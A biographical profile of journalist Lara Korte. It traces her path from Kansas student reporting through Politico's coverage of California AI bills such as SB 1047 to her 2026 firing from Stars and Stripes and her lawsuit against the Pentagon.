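# Lara Korte: political journalist and reporter on California AI policy

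## From Kansas student journalism to California Playbook, 2015 to 2022

Lara Korte is an American journalist who covered California politics for Politico from March 2022 to December 2024 and co-wrote California Playbook, its email newsletter on the subject. Readers of AI policy news came across her work there because she was already covering the California Legislature when it took up AI regulation. She then reported on the US military in the Middle East for Stars and Stripes, a news organization for service members that the Pentagon partly funds, until the Pentagon moved to fire her in August 2026 and she sued, according to KCUR's *Kansas journalism graduate sues Pentagon after being fired from military publication* (2026).

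No published profile lists a technology beat among her earlier jobs. Stars and Stripes' *Lara Korte*, a short staff biography, mentions degrees in political science and journalism and jobs at a newspaper in Austin, Texas, and one in Sacramento. Most public information about her early career comes from short biographies like this one, which name the same employers but rarely give dates.

### The University Daily Kansan

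Politico's staff biography, *Lara Korte*, calls her a native of Wichita, Kansas, and traces her start in journalism to a high school English teacher who told her she was bad at fiction and should try non-fiction. *Pentagon fires Kansas journalist at Stars and Stripes* (2026), a Kansas Press Association column by one of her former university teachers, says she grew up in Colwich, a small town outside Wichita. In a professional profile partly reproduced in Exa's *Lara Korte* (2026), Korte writes that she got her start in newsrooms at 16.

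Korte graduated from the University of Kansas in 2019, so she would have started around 2015 if she took the usual four years. The Exa profile also lists a short program on journalism and new media in Morocco in January 2017. At the University Daily Kansan, the student newspaper, she rose from reporter to news editor to editor-in-chief. She wrote or contributed to more than 200 articles there, according to a search of the newspaper's archive. Her former teacher calls her "a juggernaut" and still uses one of her projects as a classroom example, though a former teacher is unlikely to be impartial.

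Her subjects at the Kansan included sexual assault, white nationalist symbols on campus, fraternity hazing and the university's finances. The finance story, from September 2018, is the best documented because The Sentinel, an opinionated Kansas website, quoted it at length when it came out.

It concerned the university's plan to rely on revenue from foreign students. The university was building its Central District, which the Associated Press (2016) said included a science building, housing for 1,200 students, a student union, a power plant and parking. In March 2014, the Kansan reported, the university decided to recruit international students aggressively and hired a contractor, Shorelight, to attract them. It expected each one to spend $40,000 to $45,000 a year on tuition and fees, and it aimed to double its international enrollment, which was 2,283 that fall. The forecast was for nearly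 2,000 more students, who would have paid roughly $80 million a year at those prices.

By 2017 the university's internal data showed 2,182 international students, 101 fewer than at the start. The Sentinel connects the shortfall to a budget crisis that led to a hiring freeze in some areas and emergency cuts in academic departments.

The student reporters conceded that few people could have predicted the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration and visas. But they had found an early warning in the credit rating agency Moody's decision, on December 7, 2015, to change its outlook on the university from stable to negative. Fifteen days later, the university took out the construction loan anyway, through a public agency in Wisconsin. In February 2016, university officials told legislative committees that they had needed to move quickly, and that waiting for the Kansas Legislature's approval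 would probably have cost millions of dollars more. Republican lawmakers accused the university of going rogue.

The Sentinel credits the investigation to an unnamed "trio of students". Korte's former teacher counts the story among Korte's, so she was presumably one of the three. It is not known which parts of the reporting she did.

The headline of her hazing story, *What we do and don't know about 4 hazing investigations of KU fraternities*, acknowledged the story's limits. Facts about such cases were slow to come out. Lawrence Journal-World's *KU documents shed some light on hazing at suspended fraternity* describes a July 2018 disciplinary hearing over the Delta Upsilon chapter, where the allegations included sleep deprivation and "multiple incidents of violence." The chapter's lawyer did not contest the hazing but argued that it was less serious than the university claimed, comparing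 it to driving 90 miles an hour in a 65 zone. The Journal-World found that many details remained unclear even with the documents. Lawrence Journal-World's *After freeze on alcohol didn't last, KU fraternities working on other plans* reports that it emerged at a 2018 meeting that even some fraternity alumni had never heard of a tradition called "shark night."

Korte has described the student paper as the place "where I grew a spine." She wrote that to her former teacher in August 2026, within days of losing her job at Stars and Stripes, so she was looking back on her training after a dispute about press freedom. The stories partly support her description. In the enrollment investigation, the student paper used the university's own figures to question its largest financial decision in years.

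### Internships and the Cincinnati heroin project

Korte interned at The Kansas City Star, The Wichita Eagle, The Cincinnati Enquirer and The Wall Street Journal while in college, according to her Politico biography. *Korte joins Politico to co-author California Playbook* (Ahmed, 2022), a notice in the trade publication Talking Biz News, lists the same four internships. Neither source gives exact dates. The biography says that in Cincinnati she "was part of a Pulitzer Prize-winning project on the opioid epidemic."

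That project was "Seven Days of Heroin," which the Enquirer published on September 10, 2017. Terry DeMio, who covered heroin full time, and fellow reporter Dan Horn came up with the idea. DeMio felt that even compassionate people around her did not see the epidemic as she saw it every day. She and the project's editor, Amy Wilson, described how the newsroom did the work in an interview for Nieman Storyboard's *Notable Narrative*. They picked an ordinary week in July, long enough to cover days, nights and a weekend. Using DeMio's contacts, reporters went to jails, courts, methadone clinics and psychiatric hospitals and rode along with police officers. They were told to observe and not to ask anyone's opinion of the epidemic. They had 24 hours to submit an overview and up to a week to submit their notes, and they knew that a whole assignment might end up as four inches of print.

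DeMio and Horn then arranged the notes into short chronological scenes, with photographs, social media posts and recordings of emergency calls between them. Wilson's team sorted the material by day, using index cards on the wall of a "war room." The paper counted 18 deaths and 180 overdoses over the seven days, which it presented as a typical week.

The project won the 2018 Pulitzer Prize for Local Reporting, which carries $15,000. The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The Cincinnati Enquirer* praises "a riveting and insightful narrative and video." The prize went to the staff as a whole. The paper's editor, Peter Bhatia, wrote that more than four dozen reporters and photographers worked on the project, with help from ten other Ohio news sites. Nieman Storyboard, which also counts videographers, puts the number above 60.

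Korte's own contribution is less clear. Neither the prize listing nor the interview mentions her, and no profile says what she did. Wilson says that seven college interns were "fully involved," and Korte would have been one of them if her internship covered that July. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes the work of one intern, Padilla, who went to the county jail each morning, sorted through hundreds of paper arrest slips for mentions of opioids, and on her own initiative built a spreadsheet of the arrests for the reporters. Politico's wording, that Korte was part of a prize-winning project, is accurate as far as anyone can check, but calling her a Pulitzer winner would claim more than that.

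### Austin

Korte went from Kansas to Texas. Ahmed's notice lists a reporting fellowship at The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organization in Austin that covers state politics and policy. The Politico and Stars and Stripes biographies don't mention the fellowship, and its dates are not public. She also worked for the Austin American-Statesman, the city's daily newspaper. *Lara Korte*, her author page on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists her as the Statesman's higher education reporter.

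Korte reported the Statesman story *UT protesters hold final semester rally against sexual misconduct process* from the steps of the University of Texas tower, where a dozen students had gathered on a Friday, and she also took the photograph. The day was almost certainly December 6, 2019, because The Texas Tribune's *Two UT-Austin professors disciplined for sexual misconduct were allowed to resume teaching* (2019), published the day before, mentions a sit-in planned for that Friday. So she was working at the Statesman within months of graduating.

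The students objected that two professors whom the university had disciplined for sexual misconduct were still teaching. They wanted the university to publish the names of all professors it had found in violation, along with their courses and the nature of the accusations. By then, the Tribune reported, students had interrupted a class, staged sit-ins outside administrators' offices and circulated a petition. Korte reported that the administration had hired two outside consultants from a law firm to join a working group of students, faculty, staff and university leaders, whose report was due in April. One student told her that it had taken three protests to get that far.

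The story is routine and competently done, and it leaves the outcome open because the outcome was not yet known. In January 2020 the university disclosed that it had found 17 employees, three of them faculty members, in violation of its misconduct policies over about two years. The Texas Tribune's *UT-Austin announces updates to sexual misconduct policies after student protests* (2020) reports that the university announced changes to the policies in March, and attributes the January disclosure to pressure from students. Nothing suggests that Korte's reporting caused the disclosure.

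### Sacramento and the life of a bill

At some point between that rally and March 2022, Korte moved to California to work for The Sacramento Bee. The profiles do not highlight any of her stories from her time there. Politico's biography says she covered the state Capitol, and Ahmed gives her title as California political reporter.

Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom's call now* (2021) reports that a huge budget surplus and a recall election, which Governor Gavin Newsom survived, dominated 2021 at the Capitol. Democrats used the surplus to pass a $262.6 billion budget that included preschool for all four-year-olds, $600 payments to most Californians, and health insurance for low-income undocumented immigrants aged 50 and over. A Capitol reporter has to cover many subjects, which are linked by the procedure that every bill goes through.

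A bill begins in its author's house, the Assembly or the Senate, where a policy committee that specializes in its subject hears it first. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes next to the appropriations committee, which puts the more expensive bills on a "suspense file" and later decides on them all in one sitting. Bills that survive go to a vote of the full house, then repeat the process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Two Senate bills from 2021 show that the appropriations committee can decide whether a bill survives. Both had passed the Senate and an Assembly policy committee, and both went on the Assembly's suspense file on August 19. According to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking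 service, the committee held one of them a week later, which stopped it for the year even though the Senate had passed it 26 to 10. The committee released the other bill by a vote of 12 to 4. The Assembly passed that bill 54 to 22 on September 10, the Senate accepted the amendments the same day, and LegiPlex dates the governor's approval to September 23.

To cover a bill properly, a journalist has to follow it for months. A bill that is big news in spring can die in August in a committee hearing that few people watch, and the text that reaches the governor may differ a good deal from the original.

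### California Playbook

On March 9, 2022, Ahmed reported Korte's move to Politico. Korte was to write California Playbook with Jeremy B. White, who had been on Politico's California team since 2018.

The newsletter was then in its seventh year. Politico had made its name in Washington, where Mike Allen wrote the original Playbook, a daily tip sheet for people who work in politics, and the company had begun to copy the format in the states. The California version was due to start on October 8, 2015, under Carla Marinucci, who had covered state politics for the San Francisco Chronicle since 1996. In CJR's *A veteran California reporter on why she's excited to join Politico* (2015), Marinucci said there was room for it because newspapers had cut back their Sacramento bureaus. The Ventura County Star had just lost its only reporter there. "The lobbyists, the big money people," she said, knew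 that few journalists still followed their work closely. By her figures, about a fifth of the money that companies spent on lobbying came from California. Marinucci was promoting a newsletter she had just agreed to write, but CJR's own introduction to the interview also mentions a shrinking press corps.

She wanted the newsletter to mix original stories with news roundups, policy and gossip, and to connect subjects that were usually covered separately, such as Hollywood, Silicon Valley, education and drought politics. The format in Korte's time was close to that. A morning edition opened with an original item on the day's main political story, followed by shorter items, links to other outlets' reporting and a line on the governor's whereabouts. The newsletter was free, and companies and interest groups paid to sponsor editions, with their messages running between the news items. The people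 who lobbied the Legislature could therefore be the newsletter's subjects, readers and advertisers. This arrangement was common to Politico's Playbooks.

The format also limits how much of the newsletter can be credited to Korte. She shared the byline, so an unsigned item in a joint edition could be hers or her co-author's. Her Stars and Stripes biography describes her as "helming" the newsletter. Politico and KCRW, a public radio station that had her on as a guest, more accurately called her a co-author.

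Politico expanded in California the year after she arrived. *Politico adds two to its California team* (Ahmed, 2023), published that March, reproduced an internal memo in which the first priority was deeper coverage of Sacramento, "particularly in the state legislature," for "an influential California-focused audience of policy and political professionals." Later in the expansion, Dustin Gardiner, who had covered the Capitol for the San Francisco Chronicle for more than four years, became Korte's co-author. In the memo announcing his appointment, which Talking Biz News published, Politico called Playbook its "flagship newsletter on Golden State politics" and promised it "a sharpened mandate." Two of Politico's senior editors, Schatz and Kaminski, listed Gardiner's arrival alongside a new bureau chief, a health care reporter and a correspondent in Los Angeles.

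In the March 2023 memo, Politico also named energy, emissions and privacy as the issues on which it thought Sacramento mattered as much as Washington or Brussels. The list did not yet include artificial intelligence.

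## Reporting on AI bills in Sacramento, 2023 to 2024

On October 25, 2023, seven months after the memo, Korte and Gardiner (2023) published *California's next tech showdown* in Politico's California newsletter. It is one of the first AI stories known to carry Korte's byline. It opened by describing lawmakers as "hustling to make sure they don't get lapped" by the technology. Korte and Gardiner wrote that California had already set standards on digital privacy and social media, and that its lawmakers were preparing to try again on AI after "a few faltering attempts" that year.

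This subject was familiar to a Capitol reporter. The Legislature and the tech industry had fought before, and at least one of the bills that had failed that year was coming back.

### AB 331 and the Bauer-Kahan interview

The most closely watched of the failed bills was AB 331, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assemblymember whose Bay Area district includes major tech hubs. It aimed to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job, what medical care a patient receives or whether a prisoner gets parole. According to Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, the bill would have required anyone using such software to assess its impact.

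Bauer-Kahan explained the bill in a long interview in the November 1, 2023 newsletter edition, *The race to regulate AI* (Korte and Gardiner, 2023). Korte most likely asked the questions, because Bauer-Kahan's Assembly website republished the opening and credits only Korte (2023).

Korte's first questions were about whether a state should act at all. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week, and she asked what role that left for California. Bauer-Kahan called the order complementary and said her own work would go a step further. She conceded that separate state laws create a patchwork that is hard for companies to comply with, and that a single national system would have advantages, but she said nobody trusted Washington to create one fast enough. Later in the conversation, she addressed the patchwork problem by saying that other states might copy California if it passed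 a good law first. She saw a danger that another state would go first with a worse one.

Korte also asked Bauer-Kahan why she had chosen bias from such a broad field. The choice was partly tactical. Edwin Chau, a previous chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, had written several AI bills, and Bauer-Kahan said they had all failed over how to define AI. She considered a ban on discrimination in important decisions "the lowest-hanging fruit" because people could agree on it without knowing where the technology was going.

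Korte then noted that "even your bill, as narrow and low-hanging as it was, didn't pass," and asked what that meant for the path forward. Bauer-Kahan blamed "the black hole of appropriations" and a hard budget year. She said every Democrat on the policy committees had voted for the bill, and Republicans had praised it but not voted for it. Consumer Watchdog's account supports the budget explanation. The state had a $32 billion deficit, and in May legislative leaders "swiftly and secretly" chose which costly bills would survive. Because the leaders decided in secret and gave no reason, industry opposition could also have played a part.

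Korte then noted that some of California's tech leaders had criticized Biden's order as stifling innovation, and asked Bauer-Kahan to respond. Bauer-Kahan, a former regulatory lawyer, said that it was companies' job to innovate and the government's job to protect society, and that smart regulation could allow both. She gave no example of a rule that had worked this way and no estimate of compliance costs, and the published version, which Politico edited for length, includes no follow-up question. It also includes no challenge to her claim that AI was already making half of "these decisions" a year earlier, for which she cited no source.

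Korte asked whether passing an AI law would take the threat of a ballot initiative, as passing a privacy law had. Bauer-Kahan said she hoped not, but cited a poll in which 90 percent of Californians wanted AI regulated and said voters would act if legislators didn't. At the end of the interview, she said she had successfully used ChatGPT to help her son with some fairly basic math.

Bauer-Kahan promised to bring the bill back, and she did so in 2024 as AB 2930. Microsoft and the software company Workday supported it, but it ran into the same obstacle. Politico (2024) reported in an afternoon edition of the newsletter that the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the bill to cost billions of dollars. Bauer-Kahan said the specific costs in the committee's own analysis added up to only tens of millions. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the estimate reflected how broad the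 bill's terms were. The bill got further this time, but the Senate narrowed it to discrimination in employment and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it, according to Pluribus News. She held back a third version, AB 1018, in September 2025 after pressure from tech companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). Korte had asked her about the path forward in the 2023 interview, and her optimism then about consensus turned out to be premature.

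### AI becomes the Capitol's issue

On December 5, 2023, White, Gardiner and Korte (2023) predicted in their newsletter *Artificial intelligence faces its Sacramento moment* that AI would be the subject of the coming year. Every year, they wrote, one policy "has its moment in the Capitol," and interest groups prepare to sponsor or block bills. They reported that many legislators believed they had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. The dangers they listed ranged from job losses and election disruption to "apocalyptic gray goo," a joking reference to the old fear of runaway self-copying machines. They called Governor Newsom "an innovation evangelist" whose vision legislators would have to reconcile with their own.

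Amazon sponsored the edition, which directed readers to a longer article by White alone. White may also have written the introduction. The forecast was accurate. By the end of September 2024, Newsom had signed 17 AI-related bills, according to a law firm's head of AI policy quoted in Roll Call (2024). He had also vetoed the AI bill that got the most attention.

### SB 1047

That bill was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risks and add safeguards to keep the models from contributing to catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons.

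The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, sponsored the bill with other groups. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many investors opposed it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Meta's warning to lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California." Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a legislative tally showing that more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, more than three times as many as supported it.

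The newsletter covered one of the larger waves of opposition on June 21, 2024. Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) was the first report of a letter, signed by more than 140 founders, from Y Combinator, the San Francisco firm that funds young startups. A republished copy has no byline, only a contact line for Gardiner and Korte. One or both of them probably wrote the article, but it cannot be credited to Korte in particular.

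The story notes that Y Combinator's letter argued on behalf of "the little guys" even though the bill applied only to the biggest models. Wiener said that small startups had nothing to fear. The founders worried about vague wording and about liability if other people misused their models. They also argued that they could go to jail, because the bill required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the safety standards. Wiener called that claim "completely and utterly untrue."

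The newsletter reported the prison claim and the denial, but a sentence explaining perjury would have helped. Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath. A developer who lied in the certificate might have faced prosecution, but an honest certificate would not have become perjury just because someone else misused the model. The story handled its polling figure better, reporting that 77 percent of likely voters supported the bill and that the poll had been done for the bill's sponsor.

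Korte and Gardiner share the byline on the August 8 edition, *Sacramento's AI fight goes national* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). They reported on a letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. They called it an "unusual step," which is consistent with Lofgren's statement in the letter that she rarely gave the Legislature her views on state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She believed this bill would create unnecessary risks for the public and for California's economy.

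Korte and Gardiner reported her criticism alongside that of the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and wrote that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had warned of unintended consequences. Among supporters, they quoted Bengio and Hinton, who had joined other professors in calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation," and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, who described a fight between David and Goliath. They also noted that the bill had passed every committee by a wide margin, which meant the outcome probably depended on Newsom. They wrote that he could still ask for amendments but was running out of time.

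California's record helps explain why members of Congress should care about a state bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the state's policies on carbon emissions and digital privacy have long influenced the rest of the country. Korte and Gardiner similarly wrote that the bill's critics seemed to fear it would "set the tone" for rules elsewhere.

The same edition shows how close the newsletter was to the people it covered. It opened with a contest offering readers prizes for guessing which bills would die in the appropriations committees, where SB 1047 was then waiting. It also previewed a study attacking a bill that would have made online platforms pay news outlets. The study came from Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Meta and Google. The group estimated that 107 newspapers would lose 4.5 million visits a year if Meta removed news links in California.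 The item named the group's best-known member with a stake in the bill but included no response from the bill's supporters. Lawmakers later dropped the bill in favor of a deal with Google.

SB 1047 cleared its committee a week later, with amendments. Politico (2024) credited Korte as one of four reporters who helped with that afternoon's edition. When reporters asked the chair of the Senate committee to explain one of the day's decisions, she said it was "above my pay grade." Wiener had dropped a proposed new division in a state department and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. He told KQED that the changes were largely meant to win over legislators and Newsom during a budget deficit (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*). The Assembly passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed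 it on September 29.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

White and Korte's explanation appeared within three days under two headlines, *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill* and *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. The Center for AI Policy (2024), a nonprofit that favored the bill, confirms the byline and quotes two passages. In one, White and Korte write that the bill's defeat showed "the powerful forces arrayed against regulation that's seen as going too far." In the other, the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, says the bill would have pushed Congress to act. White and Korte reported that the center has ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has focused much of its effort on the dangers of AI.

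The claim in the headlines, that politics killed the bill, is stronger than the claim in the first passage. It means that Newsom would have signed the bill without the political pressure. That pressure could have come from donors, lobbyists, the state's reliance on tech for tax revenue, Democrats in Congress or Newsom's hopes of becoming president. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

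Newsom had wealthy friends in the tech industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) found that more than half a dozen tech executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Google's founders were on the guest list for his wedding, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. These ties explain why the industry could make its case to him, but they predate the bill by years, and Newsom had since signed laws that the industry fought, including limits on "addictive feeds" for minors.

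Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state government in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, so the total is at best a rough indication of their lobbying on that bill.

Tax revenue is a more plausible influence because people on both sides of the argument brought up money. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, defending Newsom against the charge of being too close to the industry, told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy tech sector was critical to paying for the state's social programs and that Newsom was "very mindful" of how many Californians work in it. Newsom also boasted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

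The best-documented intervention came from Democrats in Congress. Eight of them, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed, CalMatters reported. In the letter, they raised objections to the bill itself, such as the difficulty of holding developers of open-source software responsible for what users do with it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill but didn't ask for a veto herself. Politico reported that she might have had a family motive, because Wiener could one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi rejected this on KQED, saying of Politico, "They don't know what they're talking about," and adding that her position had "nothing to do with elections." Korte is not known to have written the Politico report.

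Presidential ambition is the explanation with the least evidence. KQED wrote only that "some have wondered" whether Newsom wanted to avoid making enemies in the industry. It added that his ambitions were presumably on hold, since Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee.

Newsom's own words are some of the best evidence that persuasion mattered. Days before he vetoed SB 1047, he said it was one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was." But the remark could mean either that he was giving in to pressure or that he had not made up his mind.

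Newsom's aides denied that he was too slow to regulate. Dee Dee Myers, who ran his business development office, said he wanted smart regulation and a process that balanced different interests. Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. First, he argued that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security." Second, he objected that it ignored how a system was used, and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model while leaving out smaller models in sensitive settings. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence.

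Newsom asked a group of experts to help the state develop such rules. One was Li, who had opposed the bill and has her own AI company (Fortune, 2024). Critics could see a conflict of interest in the choice, but Li is also one of the best-known researchers in the field and had argued her case in public, so her business may not be the reason she opposed the bill.

### The test of SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Senator Wiener, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices. That October, Wiener discussed on a Lawfare podcast what he had learned from the defeat of SB 1047.

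Neither explanation of the veto fully accounts for Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. The political pressures on him remained in 2025, when KQED was still describing him as caught between AI regulation and Silicon Valley's money, but they did not stop him from signing a safety law for the biggest developers. SB 53 is also aimed at large developers, the feature he had criticized most in SB 1047, so his objection to singling them out cannot have been decisive either, at least for a milder law.

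The biggest difference between the two bills was how much they demanded. SB 1047 would have required safeguards and exposed developers to lawsuits when things went wrong, while SB 53 centers on disclosure. When he signed SB 53, Newsom also had the experts' report, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented in June, so he could say he had waited for evidence as promised. White and Korte's more careful sentence therefore describes his record better than their headlines do. Resistance to regulation "that's seen as going too far" fits a governor who rejected the strict bill and signed the mild one. "Quash AI safety effort" fits less well, since the effort came back in a weaker form and became law.

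This is only one comparison, and the industry would also have had less reason to fight a milder bill. But Newsom's other decisions in 2025 followed a similar pattern. That autumn he vetoed the year's most closely watched children's AI bill, which would have restricted children's use of AI chatbots, and signed 16 other technology bills, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Most-Watched Children's AI Bill, Signs 16 Others Targeting Tech*.

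### Korte's own views on AI

Korte has not said in any known interview, panel or social media post how dangerous she thinks AI is or whether she supported SB 1047. The most likely place to find her views is a Politico podcast episode, *Inside Gavin Newsom's veto*, in which she and White talked to the host, Annie Rees. The published description mentions only a conversation about "what happened and what's ahead," and no transcript appears to be public.

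Korte's stories are poor evidence of her own views. The August 2024 edition calls the bill's opponents "powerful — and very wealthy," which might suggest sympathy with Wiener, and the December 2023 edition mentions the risk of "stifling a promising new technology," which might suggest the opposite. Both editions have shared bylines, and both phrases describe what the people in the story were worried about. Korte also put the innovation objection to Bauer-Kahan, as political reporters do when they ask a bill's author to answer its critics.

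## Stars and Stripes and the dispute over her firing, 2024 to 2026

Korte joined Stars and Stripes in December 2024 as its Middle East reporter, based in Germany, where she lived among service members. *Kansas journalism grad sues the Pentagon after being fired* (Maya Smith, 2026) quotes her as saying that she went out to bases in the region, where she got to "live and work alongside the military community," and that she thought of the paper as "a hometown newspaper for these military families." As in Sacramento, she wrote about her own readers, who were now troops and their relatives instead of lobbyists and legislative aides.

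In early 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war became her main subject. In an NPR interview published by the Texas public radio station KTTZ, *After high-profile firings by the Pentagon, is Stars & Stripes still independent?* (2026), she said she had closely followed the evacuation of military families and civilian employees from Bahrain, which has the only US base in the region where families may live with service members. Parents told her about hiding in closets with their toddlers for days, listening to drones hit high-rises.

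In August she talked to many of the evacuated families about their lives since the evacuation. They were safe but did not know where they would live next. One person had paid $40,000 up front for rental cars and short-term rentals and had children sleeping on the floor of temporary housing. The families wanted answers from the Pentagon, which was also Korte's employer.

### A newspaper inside the Defense Department

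The Defense Department owns Stars and Stripes and employs its journalists. Taxpayers provide roughly half of its $29 million annual budget, according to a person familiar with its operations cited in CBS News' *Pentagon moves to fire publisher and editor of Stars and Stripes*. About 1.4 million people see its work on an average day, and the print edition still reaches troops in places with poor internet access.

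The paper's editorial independence came partly from Congress and partly from rules the department had set for itself. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), a nonprofit that gives journalists legal help, traced the history in a court brief supporting Korte. The military founded the modern paper during the First World War and revived it during the Second, when General Eisenhower wanted no censorship except for security.

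Commanders did not always respect that. In 1984 the department issued an instruction that took away their authority to withhold news they thought might hurt morale. But the instruction also described the paper's job as reporting, not investigating, and set up an advisory board that could delay or withhold stories. Congress ordered a study, and in 1988 its auditors at the General Accounting Office reviewed hundreds of allegations of censorship and found that dozens had merit.

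In 1993, the department replaced those rules with a regulation and directive that allowed investigative reporting and listed the circumstances in which officials could order the paper to withhold news. The new rules also created an ombudsman, an outside journalist who would watch over the paper's independence. A federal judge found in 2003 that the paper and its employees should have First Amendment protections. In a 2013 defense law, Congress required the paper to have offices separate from the department's media operation, to protect the paper's independence in fact and in appearance.

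The Reporters Committee wrote that the paper "is and has always been an independent press outlet," though the auditors' findings from the 1980s make "always" hard to defend. Congress repeatedly backed the paper's independence, but many of the detailed protections were in a department regulation, which the department could try to withdraw.

### The changes of 2026

On January 15, 2026, Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, announced that the department would turn Stars and Stripes' content "away from woke distractions that syphon morale" and toward warfighting, weapons systems and fitness. The department rescinded the 1993 regulation and directive that month.

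Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg then issued an interim policy in a March 9 memo. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers* (2026) lists its main terms. Feinberg wrote that Stars and Stripes would continue to "operate with editorial independence." He also banned wire service stories, comic strips and editorial cartoons unless the Pentagon's public affairs chief granted an exception, and he stopped reporters from filing Freedom of Information Act requests on the paper's behalf. All content had to be consistent with "good order and discipline," a phrase from military law. The paper's staff found the memo on the department's website.

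According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Stars and Stripes and Lawsuits* (2026), Feinberg also barred the paper from reporting "controlled unclassified information," a label for material that is not secret but that military leaders consider sensitive.

The Pentagon argued that the paper exists to give service members news that commercial outlets do not usually cover, and that anyone can now read wire stories online. Parnell said in March that the department was restoring "an independent news source for service members stationed overseas." That is a coherent case for dropping reprints and comics, but it does not explain why an independent paper's reporters should give up records requests or why their stories should meet a standard of military discipline. Erik Slavin, the editor-in-chief, asked whether staff members in the military could face legal trouble over a story the department disliked,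 and said he did not know.

Jacqueline Smith, the ombudsman, criticized the changes in a column on April 8. The department dismissed her ten days later without explanation, according to the lawsuit she filed in June. Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she had been outspoken about the independence of Stars and Stripes and that "all of this speaking out made me vulnerable." Two journalists on the paper's advisory board sued separately over the March policy, and Parnell called their suit "without merit."

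### The CBS interview and the separation notices

Korte and Slavin appeared on *CBS Sunday Morning* on July 5, in a segment about the conflict over the paper. Slavin said an order to replace an accurate story with one written by the Pentagon would be a red line. Korte said she worked for the paper and "not for the Pentagon, not for any administration, not for any policymaker," and that her job was to cover the military community. She also said she did not feel anyone had stopped her from covering a specific story.

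She told Columbia Journalism Review that her bosses afterwards complimented her "accurate statements" and "levelheaded comments." But they were losing control of the paper. That summer the Pentagon installed Navy Captain William Urban, a public affairs officer, as deputy to the publisher, Max Lederer, without consulting Lederer. In the third week of August, Lederer announced that he would retire on September 30 because his understanding of the paper's mission differed "in fundamental ways" from that of the Pentagon's leaders.

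On Friday, August 21, the Pentagon sent separation notices to Korte, Slavin and Lederer. Korte was working on a story when hers arrived by email. The charge was insubordination. She told her former teacher, who was writing for the Kansas Press Association, that the notice singled out her remark about whom she worked for. She said Pentagon officials had never complained to her about her coverage.

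Korte meant the remark as a statement about who decided what she wrote. In that sense it matched the policy in effect when she took the job, and even the March memo, in which Feinberg still promised editorial independence. The remark was wrong as a statement about employment, since the Defense Department did employ her. The Pentagon did not publicly explain how it understood the remark, and a spokesman declined to comment to CBS News that day.

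Also on August 21, Urban published an open letter on the paper's website saying he was now part of a team "committed to editorially independent journalism." He told the Associated Press that he had no formal experience in journalism but more than 20 years in military communications (Noveck, 2026, *Stars and Stripes editor, reporter fired for insubordination after doing CBS interview*).

### The lawsuit

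The three sued in federal court in Washington on August 27. They argued that the firings violated the First Amendment and the department's own personnel rules. They asked for their jobs back, legal fees and a ruling that the January repeal was unlawful. In the complaint, they call it an "attempted" repeal because the department gave the public no notice or chance to comment.

*L4GG Sues Pentagon to Halt Retaliatory Firings*, a statement from Lawyers for Good Government, one of the groups representing them, gives their version of events. In a July performance review, Parnell accused senior staff of "open rebellion" and wrote that the most important element was "the faithful administration of POTUS policies." On August 11 the paper reported that families of sailors on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln were worried about the crew's mental health after a very long deployment. The next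 day, the lawyers say, Pentagon officials told Lederer to start firing Slavin and Korte over the CBS interview. He questioned the legal basis and refused, which became part of the insubordination charge against him.

The carrier story ran under the byline of Korte's colleague Alison Bath. So even on the plaintiffs' account, the Pentagon punished Korte for the interview, not for a story of her own, though Bath's story prompted it to act.

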